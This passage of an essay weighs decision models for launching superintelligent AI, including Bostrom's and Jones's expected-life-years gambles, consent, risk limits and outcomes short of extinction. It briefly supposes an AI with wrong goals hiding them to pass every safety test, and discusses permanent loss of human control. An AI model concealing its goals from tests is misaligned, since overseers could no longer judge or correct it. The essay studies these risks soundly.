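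Averaging the estimates of risk can hide the value of finding out more. Suppose the 40-year-old thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or 95 percent. The average is 50 percent, below her limit of 64 percent, and gambling at once gives her 55 expected years. If she could first find out which figure was right, she could accept the gamble at 5 percent and refuse it at 95 percent. That would give her about 72 expected years, 17 more than gambling at once.

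Bostrom adds tests to a later version of his model, where they always help, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch. In that version, an AI with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. Real tests might be much less informative. If an AI with the wrong goals hid them, as Kokotajlo fears, it could pass every test and still be very dangerous.

Waiting can also reduce the risk. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out spending on safety, and that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for pauses that make AI safer. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he reported that a pause was warranted in some of the cases he had examined.

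### Gambling with other people's lives

A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's comparison of the two puts a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analyzing the consequences is useful regardless of who should decide. He also expected the actual decision to come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

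People's interests conflict even if they agree about the odds. Suppose launching AI carries a 60 percent risk of killing everyone, and a woman of 80 has nine years left without AI but would have 70 if it succeeds. Launching raises her expected remaining years from 9 to 28. Her ten-year-old grandson has 70 years left without AI and would have 140 if it succeeds, so launching lowers his expected years from 70 to 56. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that a policy that gives priority to the worst-off would therefore launch sooner. But that policy would expose the grandson to a risk he has good reason to refuse.

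Governments expose people to risks without asking each of them, for instance when they allow planes to fly over houses, but they usually keep those risks very small. Britain's safety regulator has treated a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of death as about the most that an industry may impose on the public, which comes to 0.4 percent over 40 years. A higher limit might be reasonable for AI because it could give people another 70 years of life, which an industrial plant can't, but 27 percent is more than 60 times as high.

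Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, since some will die of diseases that AI might have cured. A government that delays AI owes them an explanation too. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save her, and neither model includes that distinction. Jones notes that in his model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, and they should set a lower limit on acceptable risk than his.

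### Outcomes between death and success

The simple gamble ends in either death or success, but a lasting loss of control could leave people alive in very different conditions. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills the 40-year-old and a 30 percent chance that it succeeds and leaves people in charge. In the remaining 50 percent of cases, she lives for 110 years without control, each worth half an ordinary year. Her expected value in ordinary years is

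$0.3 \times 110 + 0.5 \times 55 = 60.5$

That is better than the 40 she has now. But suppose people who lose control also become poor, and she lives only 20 more years, each worth a quarter of an ordinary one. The total is then

$0.3 \times 110 + 0.5 \times 5 = 35.5$

She should now refuse, although the chance of death hasn't changed. An estimate of p(doom) that counts only deaths can't tell these cases apart.

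Bostrom counts only extinction as doom. He adds that people could tolerate an even higher probability that superintelligence has the wrong goals, perhaps as high as 100 percent on his assumptions, because such an AI might not kill everyone. This makes sense only if the survivors have long lives worth living, which survival alone doesn't guarantee.

Some outcomes could be worse than death. Commenting on Bostrom's paper, cousin_it worried that powerful people might build AI that obeyed only them and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did everything better, and cousin_it answered that some people enjoy dominating others. If so, life extension would make matters worse by prolonging the servitude. If each miserable year cancels out one good year, a 5 percent chance of 110 miserable years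 would lower the expected value of the gamble by 5.5 good years.

The models also assume that someone decides when to launch. Bostrom concedes that there may be no such moment, and that companies may instead release AI and build it into the economy gradually. If Klein is right about the many small handovers, people might never get to weigh the total risk against the total gain. At Jones's 1 percent a year, they might accept each year's risk in return for 10 percent growth. Over 40 years, however, the chance of extinction would reach one in three, which the same people might have refused as a single choice.
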